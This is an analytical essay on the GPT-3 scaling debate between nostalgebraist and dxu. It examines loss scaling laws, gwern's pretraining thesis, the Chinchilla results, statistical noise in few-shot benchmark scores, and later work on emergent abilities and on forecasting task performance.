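OpenAI followed this advice. The GPT-3 family included a model with about 3 billion parameters that took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, though it was almost ten times as large. To test the law, Brown and colleagues plotted loss against training compute for their eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The trend continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

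This comes much closer to what dxu had asked for. The formula was published in January, and the experiment could have contradicted it in May. But the formula predicted only loss. Kaplan and colleagues had explicitly left open whether a lower loss would improve results on language tasks, and had suggested that the smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

nostalgebraist accepted the forecast and its success. He called the scaling of loss "remarkably smooth and predictable" and agreed that it continued to 175 billion parameters. He brought it up as a contrast with the few-shot scores, which he found flat or noisy on many tasks, while dxu pointed to tasks where they had jumped. Nobody in the exchange disputed the loss curve. They disagreed about what a lower loss was good for.

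### Why the last fractions of a bit might matter

gwern's essay contains the fullest argument that a lower loss is good for nearly everything. He calls it the pretraining thesis. People write text for reasons, about a world with causes, objects and other people in it, so text carries traces of all these things. A model that has to predict the next piece of text ever more accurately will run out of easy regularities, and can then improve only by capturing something of what lies behind the words.

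gwern walks through this in bits per character, with illustrative numbers based on small networks he had watched in training. A program that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur cuts that to about 5. Learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together, such as nautical terms in a sea story, to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences.

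By then the remaining errors add very little to the average prediction error, even if they are glaring to a reader. gwern's example is a sentence of about 70 characters in which a woman called Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses the pronoun at random wastes one bit. Spread over the sentence, that is 0.014 bits per character, which would barely show on a graph. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead ten sentences later improves the average by far less. gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and estimated that models were still more than 0.4 bits short. He argued that this gap had to contain everything the models got wrong, including logic, common sense and the motives of characters in a story.

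He also had a theory of why ability might appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Neural networks are "lazy", in his word, and learn whatever shortcut lowers the loss soonest. For arithmetic, the shortcut is to memorise sums. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so at first it memorises them. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise. With enough data and parameters, the general method takes less space than memorising, and the network may switch to it. gwern thought GPT-3 had acquired its ability to learn from prompts in much the same way.

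From this he drew what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He contrasted this with the view he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that researchers still had to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

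The pretraining thesis has a gap, because a model can match a person's average loss without predicting every string as well as the person does. It might do much better on song lyrics and legal boilerplate, and much worse on which characters are still alive in chapter nine of a novel. gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every string as well as a person does, but matching the average doesn't show that a model meets that condition.

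### Why gwern had doubted it

For years gwern himself was not persuaded. He thought the thesis was logically impeccable, but it felt to him like a magic trick that turned some information theory and a human benchmark into intelligence. Computer science has plenty of methods that solve everything in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to run, and he saw no reason why text prediction should be different.

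He listed ways it might have failed. The subtle regularities might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. Models might have to be impossibly large. The architecture might be unable to represent abstractions at all, in which case the loss would level off early. Or a model might keep improving forever by absorbing more facts and phrases, without getting better at reasoning.

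GPT-3 was strong evidence against some of these. The loss had not levelled off, and the model had not needed an impossible size or budget. gwern estimated that it cost around $5 million and used only twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The last possibility is harder to dismiss, because a loss curve looks the same whether a model is learning to reason or learning more trivia. Brown and colleagues raised a version of this worry, that the falling loss might come from "spurious details" of the training text, and answered it with the benchmark results, which nostalgebraist found unimpressive.

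gwern did not think much of the benchmarks either. Nothing in the raw scores on tests such as LAMBADA, he wrote, would lead anyone to expect the funny and inventive text that GPT-3 produced. He wanted new tests that could measure it. On this he was closer to nostalgebraist than the tone of their exchange suggests.

### How far the loss fell

gwern tried to say how large the improvement was. He took the line that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their results:

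L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and about 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times as much. He calculated GPT-2's loss as 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10. He concluded that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, and asked what a further cut of about 30% might bring.

The comparison mixes bits, which a base-2 logarithm gives, with nats, which the formula gives. Kaplan and colleagues state that their losses are in nats, and their own compute formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3's budget, almost the same as the later fit. Their parameter formula gives 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size, which matches the natural logarithm of 10. The figures in consistent units are as follows.

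| Model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss in nats per token | Loss in bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | not used in the estimate | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| Hypothetical successor | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

So the loss fell by about a quarter, while perplexity nearly halved. The exact percentage is uncertain because the GPT-3 figures are points on a fitted line and the two models' test texts differed somewhat, but the loss cannot have halved. Under the formula, halving the loss takes nearly 2 million times the compute. If GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, GPT-2 would have been trained with only about 0.002 petaflop/s-days. That is enough for a model of its size to read 19 million tokens, but GPT-2's training text contained about 9 billion.

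The error does not affect gwern's forecast for the successor, which compares two losses measured in nats. But with the error corrected, the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by slightly more, in percentage terms, than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. Gwern had presented the next cut as the smaller one, 30% after 50%, and wondered what it would bring given how much the first had brought. If the first step brought as much as he believed, his argument was stronger than he realised.

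A similar slip affects his estimate of the distance to human performance. In a footnote, he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, so he halved its loss from 1.73 to 0.86. He calculated that reaching this target would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. His evidence for "twice" consisted of perplexities, and halving a perplexity subtracts 0.69 nats from the loss. That gives a target of 1.04, which the same formula reaches with about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute.

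The human benchmark in the pretraining thesis is even less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues' web text averaged 4.3 characters per token, so GPT-3's 2.50 bits per token come to about 0.58 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that gwern gave for people. GPT-2's figure would be 0.77. Subtracting the human average from a model's therefore could not measure how much understanding the model lacked. Nor does the comparison show that GPT-3 understood text better than its readers did, because the human estimates come from other texts, and the range that gwern quotes, from work by Claude Shannon in 1951, runs from 0.6 to 1.3. The thesis survives only as the more modest claim that small gains in loss, late in training, can reflect large gains in ability.

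### Whether GPT-3 was near the end of the line

A power law with no lower limit cannot hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, and they had also found that their formulas contradicted each other.

Under their recipe, the amount of training text grows slowly with compute (C), roughly as C^0.26. The data formula limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text. Combining the two gives a limit that falls only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute formula has the loss falling faster, as C^(−0.05), so at some point the compute formula must predict a loss lower than the text allows. They put that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They described it as many orders of magnitude away and conjectured that it might be where transformers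 had extracted all the reliable information in language.

GPT-3 came out four months later. It used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute and reached a loss of about 1.73. nostalgebraist argued on his blog in 2020 that the model was therefore almost at the limit of the scaling law. If he was right, the law whose successful prediction had impressed his critics would soon stop holding.

Others replied that the location of the crossing was too uncertain to support this. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and GPT-3 showed no sign of departing from the trend line. It also read 2,048 tokens at a time where their models had read 1,024, and a longer context might give a model more to learn from. The arithmetic supports the reply. With the rounded constants printed in the paper, the curves cross at about 1.5 nats and 100,000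 petaflop/s-days, nearly 30 times GPT-3's compute. Changing an exponent in the third decimal place can move the supposed end of progress by a factor of several.

nostalgebraist had nevertheless found a real problem. The formulas could not all be right, and the part that gave way was the advice to economise on text.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind repeated the analysis and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. Developers normally shrink the size of a model's adjustments during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length throughout. Measurements taken early in a long schedule made training on less text look worse than it would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run.

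DeepMind tested its recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on most tests.

By this standard GPT-3, with its 300 billion tokens, had read far too little. A model of its size called for about 3.5 trillion. For the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of roughly 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and expected a lower loss. DeepMind's fitted formula shows where the weakness lay:

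L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 nats and the third is 0.25. Quadrupling GPT-3's training text would have reduced its loss more than making the model infinitely large. The three terms total 2.00, which is not comparable with the earlier 1.73 because DeepMind used different text and divided it into different tokens.

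That result left the core of the scaling reading intact, because loss still fell predictably with compute. But it also showed that GPT-3's compute could have produced a better model, and that its most advertised feature, the 175 billion parameters, was less valuable than training data. gwern had looked forward to models with trillions of parameters and thought them affordable at $10 million to $100 million. By DeepMind's figures, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times what GPT-3 was trained on. The supply of text, which he had listed among his old doubts, was a serious constraint after all.

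The constant term also matters for the pretraining thesis, because a percentage of total loss understates progress if most of that loss is unavoidable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that distance from this unavoidable floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant gain in quality. By DeepMind's formula, GPT-3 was only about 0.31 nats above the floor, so a reduction of 0.1 nats would remove 5% of its total loss but about a third of the avoidable part.

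### Forecasts after GPT-3

OpenAI later made the kind of prediction dxu had asked for. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results. The formula was again a power law, this time with a constant added for the loss that no model can remove.

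That is better evidence for a scaling law for loss than GPT-3 was, but outsiders cannot use it to extend GPT-3's curve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code and withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute. Without such figures for the largest models of 2025 and 2026, nobody outside the companies can check whether those models' pretraining loss still follows the predicted line. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses the diminishing returns built into the original formulas, under which each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. How much that reduction matters depends on how it affects a model's scores on actual tasks.

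## Whether few-shot scores would keep rising with model size

The last appendix of the GPT-3 paper gives a score for every task, model size and prompt setting, in one very large table and several pages of small graphs. Both sides of the LessWrong dispute looked at those graphs and came away with opposite forecasts. nostalgebraist told dxu that he would have been more impressed by a clear trend, with room to grow, towards much better few-shot performance in still larger models. He did not see one. He sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves:

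| Shape of the few-shot curve | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Mostly flat by 175 billion parameters, with a gap to fine-tuned models that seemed unlikely to close | WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD, PIQA, OpenBookQA, ANLI and at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests |
| So noisy that the gains from size might be large or close to zero | BoolQ, CB, WSC |
| More encouraging | COPA, ARC, Winogrande, many translation tasks, tests of completing a passage, and the invented tasks such as arithmetic |

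He granted that the average over all tasks grew slowly and steadily, but he thought this average hid the differences that mattered.

dxu replied that a flat curve has two possible explanations. The architecture may be unsuited to the task, in which case more parameters will do little. Or 175 billion parameters may still be too few, and at some larger size the score will shoot up, something like a phase change in physics. nostalgebraist had assumed the first explanation without arguing for it, dxu said, although the same appendix contained examples of the second.

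dxu listed eight. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CB (whether a text commits its speaker to a claim) and the third round of ANLI, the score was flat or erratic up to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, and people wrote its questions specifically to fool a language model. The other five changes came at smaller sizes. RTE, an easier test of the same kind as ANLI, and WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had supposedly improved very regularly after 2.7 billion parameters. SQuAD v2, a reading test, jumped at 1.3 billion. Arithmetic and the removal of random symbols from words took off after 6.7 billion.

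nostalgebraist's first reaction was that this seemed fair and important, and that he might not have been looking for it. Then he went back to the graphs and decided that the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise". They looked to him like the bouncing around that one gets from too little data per plotted point. He didn't think further argument about how to read graphs would be productive, and the exchange on this point stopped there.

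### How flat the flat curves were

The numbers behind the graphs support him best on reading comprehension. On DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a passage, the few-shot score rose from 32.3 at 13 billion parameters to 36.5 at 175 billion. That is about 1.1 points for each of the 3.75 doublings in size, compared with 2.9 per doubling over the smaller models. At the slower rate, GPT-3 would have needed another 47 doublings to match the best fine-tuned system. Gains on QuAC, which tests answering questions in conversation, slowed in much the same way.

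The trend on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is less clear. GPT-3 gained 4.6 points over the last increase in model size and finished at 65.4, against 87.2 for the best fine-tuned model. "Flat" is a harsh description of a curve that rose at nearly every size, but at the pace of that last increase, closing the gap would still take about 18 doublings in model size.

Two other tasks do not belong in his first group. On PIQA, GPT-3 had already beaten the fine-tuned record, leaving aside the doubt about leaked test questions, so there was no gap to the record left to close. Brown and colleagues did describe its improvement with size as shallow, and people still scored over 10% higher. On ReCoRD, the curve was flat at the end because there was little left to gain, with GPT-3 scoring 90.2 against a record of 92.5.

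On MultiRC, where each question about a paragraph can have several right answers, the share of questions that the model answered completely correctly rose from 25.0% to 32.5% over the last step in model size. That wasn't flat, and it was a larger rise than the BoolQ jump on dxu's list. nostalgebraist counted ARC as encouraging although GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned system by 27 points on the harder half of its school science questions. nostalgebraist seems to have sorted the tests mainly by slope, which is difficult to judge by eye on graphs with eight points.

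### How much of it was noise

Part of the noise is easy to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. The table applies this to the last increase in model size, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, using the few-shot scores in the appendix.

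| Task | Questions | 13 billion | 175 billion | Rise | Standard error of the rise | Rise ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CB | 56 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| RTE | 277 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| WSC | 104 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,500 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Removing symbols | 10,000 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 39.9 | 0.6 | over 60 |
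| MultiRC | 953 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| COPA | 100 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The first six rows are from dxu's list. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, but both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, so it may overstate the noise a little.

CB had the most dramatic jump among the ordinary language tests, but it is the weakest evidence. The test has only 56 questions, so a 16-point jump means that the larger model got 46 right and the smaller one 37. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had already got 39. dxu also chose the most striking curves from more than 40, and about one curve in a collection that size would be expected to rise by two standard errors by luck. WSC did not improve over the last step, so "very regular improvement" up to 175 billion parameters was a misreading. It was also wrong for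 RTE, where the score fell from 56.3 to 49.5 between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters before it rose.

BoolQ has nearly 60 times as many questions as CB, and its rise of almost seven standard errors is not a sampling accident, though nostalgebraist had considered both tests too noisy to interpret. The rises on RTE and the third round of ANLI are also clear of chance. Brown and colleagues estimated the noise on ANLI as a standard deviation of 1.2%, which matches the formula's result for a model guessing among three answers on 1,500 questions. Another table in the paper lists 1,200 questions for the third round, which would reduce the rise from 3.2 standard errors to 2.9. The first two rounds, which dxu left out, rose by only 3.5 and 1.4 points on 1,000 questions each, and neither rise is clear of chance.

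Nostalgebraist was right about CB and WSC, and dxu was right about BoolQ, RTE, one round of ANLI and the symbol task. COPA, which nostalgebraist himself found encouraging, has 100 questions, and the two largest models' scores differ by six answers.

### What the calculation leaves out

Besides the sampling of questions, the choice of solved examples in the prompt also adds noise to the scores. The paper's study of leaked test questions provides a check on this, because it reran GPT-3 with a different random draw of examples. The BoolQ score fell from 77.5 to 76.0, RTE from 72.9 to 71.5, and CB from 82.1 to 80.4. Shifts of that size do not undermine the BoolQ result.

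The format of the prompt matters more. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 60.5 on BoolQ, 5.7 points below the 13-billion-parameter model. That drop is nearly five standard errors, so by the sampling calculation it is more certain than the jump on RTE. But with a single example, GPT-3 scored 76.7. It evidently had the knowledge to answer many more of the questions, but didn't use it when the prompt contained no examples. A curve of prompted scores therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

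The last source of noise is training itself. OpenAI trained one model of each size, so nobody knows how much a second 175-billion-parameter model would have differed from the first. Even the BoolQ jump could therefore reflect slow, steady growth, if the 13-billion model scored slightly low by chance and the largest slightly high. The three models from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters all scored about 70, and the largest model, 3.75 doublings bigger than the 13-billion one, scored 7 points higher. Averaged from 2.7 billion upwards, the gain is 1.2 points per doubling.

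nostalgebraist thought the SQuAD v2 graph looked like those of the other reading tests with more noise added, and blamed the noise on a lack of data. But the test has 11,873 questions, so the sampling error in any one score is at most half a point. If the bumps in that curve are noise, they come from the prompts or the training runs.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Late in 2020 Lukas Finnveden did what many readers of these graphs had only imagined doing, and extended the curves to much larger models. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* he grouped the paper's tests into 11 categories and put them on a common scale. From each score he subtracted what a random guesser would get, then divided by the distance between guessing and the best achievable score:

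normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four options and an assumed maximum of 95%, for example, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. Finnveden partly guessed the maximums. He set them about 5% above human performance where researchers had measured it, and for translation he picked a number he called somewhat arbitrary.

Finnveden plotted these scores against loss, not parameters. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which for the small ones was far more than was optimal under the scaling laws of the time. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a graph against size understates the gains that would appear if every model had trained on the right amount of text. This is an objection to how both nostalgebraist and dxu read the appendix. Plotting against loss, however, assumes that two models with equal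 loss will do about equally well on tasks, regardless of how they reached that loss.

Most categories improved at similar rates and along roughly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, scrambled-word tasks, and ANLI, where GPT-3 had only just begun to rise above chance. He also found that the paper's best-known graph, the average over 42 benchmarks, bends upwards at the end mostly because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic tests, on which scores had improved abruptly. When he gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared.

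He concluded from this that GPT-3 was in line with the trend across smaller models. The steady trend made a sudden stop less likely, which counts against nostalgebraist's expectation of lasting gaps. It also made sudden leaps across many tasks at once less likely, which counts against reading a general phase change into dxu's list. Finnveden attributed the jumps in arithmetic and unscrambling to the narrowness of those tasks, which become easy once a model has learned the trick.

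To project further, he fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, which start slowly, climb fastest at 50% and flatten towards the maximum. He used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to convert loss into computing power. Scores close to the maximum seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute would probably be enough. He stressed that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go.

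### How the extrapolation fared

The first test came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph without changing the curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 models. The average score matched the trend, as did the scores for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The SuperGLUE score was above the trend, while the scores for passage completion, general-knowledge questions and pronoun tests were below it.

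Reading comprehension matters most here because nostalgebraist had seen nearly uniform flatness there, yet those curves had not stopped rising. Finnveden warned against making too much of the average, since the weighting was arbitrary. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he had to infer one from PaLM's size and training text, using scaling laws that DeepMind's Chinchilla work had just called into question. Google also had two more years of research to draw on. If the resulting improvements helped, PaLM's staying on the old trend meant that size alone had raised scores a little less than the trend predicted.

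Finnveden (2023), in the series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. He now placed the models using DeepMind's formula for loss, which predicts faster progress for the same compute. Google had published PaLM-2's results with one example per prompt, so he compared them with earlier one-shot scores. PaLM-2 repeated PaLM's pattern, with an average close to the trend, although its size and training data were known only from a leak. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on only four of his original benchmarks, and their average was again on trend. GPT-4 did better than he had predicted on ARC, worse on Winogrande and DROP, and about as he had predicted on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday event.

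The raw scores are easier to appreciate. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives results on these four tests with between 3 and 25 examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 | GPT-4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 51.5 | 78.5 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande | 77.7 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| DROP | 36.5 | 89.1 | 80.9 |

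Within three years, prompted models had beaten the fine-tuned records of 2020 on three of the four benchmarks. DROP is the clearest case because its curve had looked flat. Between the two largest models in the GPT-3 paper, the DROP score rose by only about one point per doubling of parameters. GPT-4 then scored 44 points higher than GPT-3, with three examples in the prompt where GPT-3 had used 20. It still fell short of the old fine-tuned record on DROP, so the gap nostalgebraist had pointed to had not quite closed there, but he was wrong to expect such curves to stay flat.

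Few-shot scores kept rising as developers scaled up and improved their models together, so GPT-4's results do not show that adding parameters alone would have raised them. By an outside estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some 64 times as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the increase came from a larger model and how much from more text. Better training methods and fine-tuning may also have raised its scores. dxu had argued about what would happen "given a fixed architecture", and no later model is a clean test of that.

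### Word in Context

GPT-3's clearest failure in the paper was on WiC (Word in Context), where its few-shot score was no better than guessing. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one pair, French doors "admit" onto a yard and a man "admitted" his errors, so the meanings differ. With no examples in the prompt, models of every size scored 0%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that they weren't producing answers in the required form.

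Word in Context was the first task nostalgebraist named when he listed gaps he thought unlikely to close. A later comment under his post reported that Matt Brockman, a programmer with early access to GPT-3, had closed half the gap just by writing a better prompt. According to the notes accompanying *Re-Running Word in Context*, the code for a later repeat of the test, Brockman had posted the method on an obscure wiki in 2020 without writing it up properly.

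The method was to make the model work out an intermediate step. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, gave it 10 examples, each of which spelled out what the word meant in the first sentence and then in the second before stating whether the two meanings matched. He wrote separate sets of examples for nouns and verbs. Davinci was OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3 model in its API, and Brockman ran the original version and three successors on the development set:

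| Model | Plain text | Structured data | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original davinci | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| text-davinci-001 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| text-davinci-002 | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| text-davinci-003 | 68% | 69% | 67% |

The development set has 638 questions, so 60% is about five standard errors above chance. It closes nearly 40% of the distance from guessing to the fine-tuned record of 76.1, a little less than predicted in the comment. Brockman tried several formats on the same questions, which slightly inflates the best score. He also warned that OpenAI might have trained the newer models on those questions, so their improvement is less certain than the original model's result. The format can matter a lot, since text-davinci-002 scored 39% with one prompt and 65% with another that looked like code.

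Neither of dxu's two explanations, that the architecture was incapable of the task or that the model needed more parameters to rise above chance, fits this history. The same model that had appeared to have no ability scored well above chance when a prompt let it write down both meanings first. A few-shot curve can therefore be flat because nobody has yet found a suitable prompt. The left-to-right reading that Brown and colleagues suspected may still be part of the reason the score was 60 and not 76.

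### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022 dxu's phase changes became a research topic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples from several model families. In a typical case, the score stays near chance as training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climbs steeply.

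WiC was among their examples. With one solved example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing, but the largest PaLM model did. Wei and colleagues pointed out that people had taken GPT-3's failure as a sign that scaling might never solve the task, and that more scaling then did. This seems to support dxu's second hypothesis, though Brockman's result complicates the example. He had shown that a model of GPT-3's size could already beat guessing with a different prompt, so PaLM's new ability was doing the task with the original one.

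Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the accuracy from 3% to 33%, and raising it to 0.95 gives 77%. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though p improves steadily. A small test makes this worse, because a model with a true accuracy of 1% will usually score zero on 50 questions.

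"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sharp jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Scoring the same answers by how many digits would need correcting turned the sharp jump into a smooth curve. Keeping the strict score but using many more problems showed that the smaller models were better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option gets the highest probability. Choosing a suitably harsh metric also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it.

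The symbol-removal task on dxu's list fits this explanation. From the smallest model to the largest, few-shot accuracy was 0.1, 0.3, 2.2, 4.2, 6.6, 11.0, 27.3 and 67.2%. If we assume, for illustration, that getting a word right takes five equally difficult steps, the success rate per step is 26, 31, 47, 53, 58, 64, 77 and 92%. The rate per step rises fairly evenly, even though accuracy on the whole task rises sharply in the largest models.

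The jumps may still be important. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one that is wrong in only one digit, and the strict score measures what that person cares about. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that on some emergent tasks the loss improves smoothly while accuracy is still at chance. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it is available before the jump and someone knows how to convert it into the score that matters.

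The metric argument weakens the idea of a phase change, in which a model acquires something new at a critical size. But it also means that a flat score is poor evidence that a model has stopped improving, because the probability of a right answer may be rising without changing the score. dxu's practical conclusion, that one should not treat a flat curve as permanent, is therefore stronger without the phase-change analogy.

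### Predicting task scores from scale

Average benchmark scores have proved much easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) looked at 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, followed a fairly smooth S-curve. In a fuller 2024 version by David Owen of Epoch AI, forecasts across one order of magnitude of compute missed by an average of about 6 percentage points for a combined BIG-Bench score and about 18 points for single tasks.

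That largely explains how two careful readers could disagree so completely about one appendix. The average over all tasks was the part of the data that supported a forecast, but nostalgebraist set it aside because it hid the variation. He and dxu both preferred to argue about the individual curves, which supported very little.

Developers have since made some progress in predicting scores on single tasks. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the success rate on a subset of programming problems, which excluded the hardest ones, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), used a series of small models to predict a larger model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then predicted its accuracy from that loss. Training all the small models took about 1% as much compute as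 training the two larger models they tested the method on. The forecasts were within 2 points for both larger models on four multiple-choice tests. On four others the average error was about 7 points, and errors tended to be larger on tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, reported a less encouraging result. They re-examined existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, the curve was noisy or flat, rose suddenly, or fell. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could change the kind of curve.

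## Whether GPT-3 learned from its examples or only recognised the task

Few-shot scores rise when solved examples in the prompt help a model, whether it learns the task from them or recognises one it learned in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined "meta-learning" to cover both. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist objected that this definition is nearly a tautology, because it counts anything that makes extra examples help as meta-learning. He thought a casual reader would take the word to mean that GPT-3 can pick up new tasks on the fly.

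Telling learning from recognition requires a task that is unlikely to be in the model's training data. Brown and colleagues devised several such tasks, and their best evidence for learning came from puzzles about the letters in words.

### Unscrambling words

They took 10,000 common English words, distorted each one in five ways, and asked the models to restore the original. Brown and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers for GPT-3:

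| Distortion | Example | No examples | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n (succession) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Letters moved round in a cycle | lyinevitab (inevitably) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt (opponent) | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, only first and last letters fixed | criroptuon (corruption) | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
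| Letters reversed | stcejbo (objects) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 could solve hardly any of these word puzzles without examples, and the puzzles seemed unlikely to be in its training text. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", but admitted that they could not confirm what the training text contained. They added that the puzzles are harder for a language model than they look, because it reads tokens rather than letters and has to work out how the tokens are spelt before it can rearrange the letters.

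The graph that nostalgebraist missed on his first reading plots accuracy on the symbol task against the number of examples (K). According to its title, larger models make "increasingly efficient use of in-context information". The scores in the appendix suggest a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3's advantage over the 13-billion-parameter model came almost entirely from the first example. With one example, the smaller model scored 6.6% and GPT-3 scored 45.4%. From there to 100 examples, the smaller model gained 20.7 points and GPT-3 gained 21.8.

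An example that mainly told the model what to do would likely produce an early jump of that kind. Without examples, the prompt for all five puzzles only asked the model to unscramble the letters into a word, and didn't mention stray symbols. People also put symbols between letters on the web, for instance to get a word past a filter. The cycled letters are better evidence of learning because hardly anyone writes that way, and the score on that puzzle rose from 3.7% to 37.9%.

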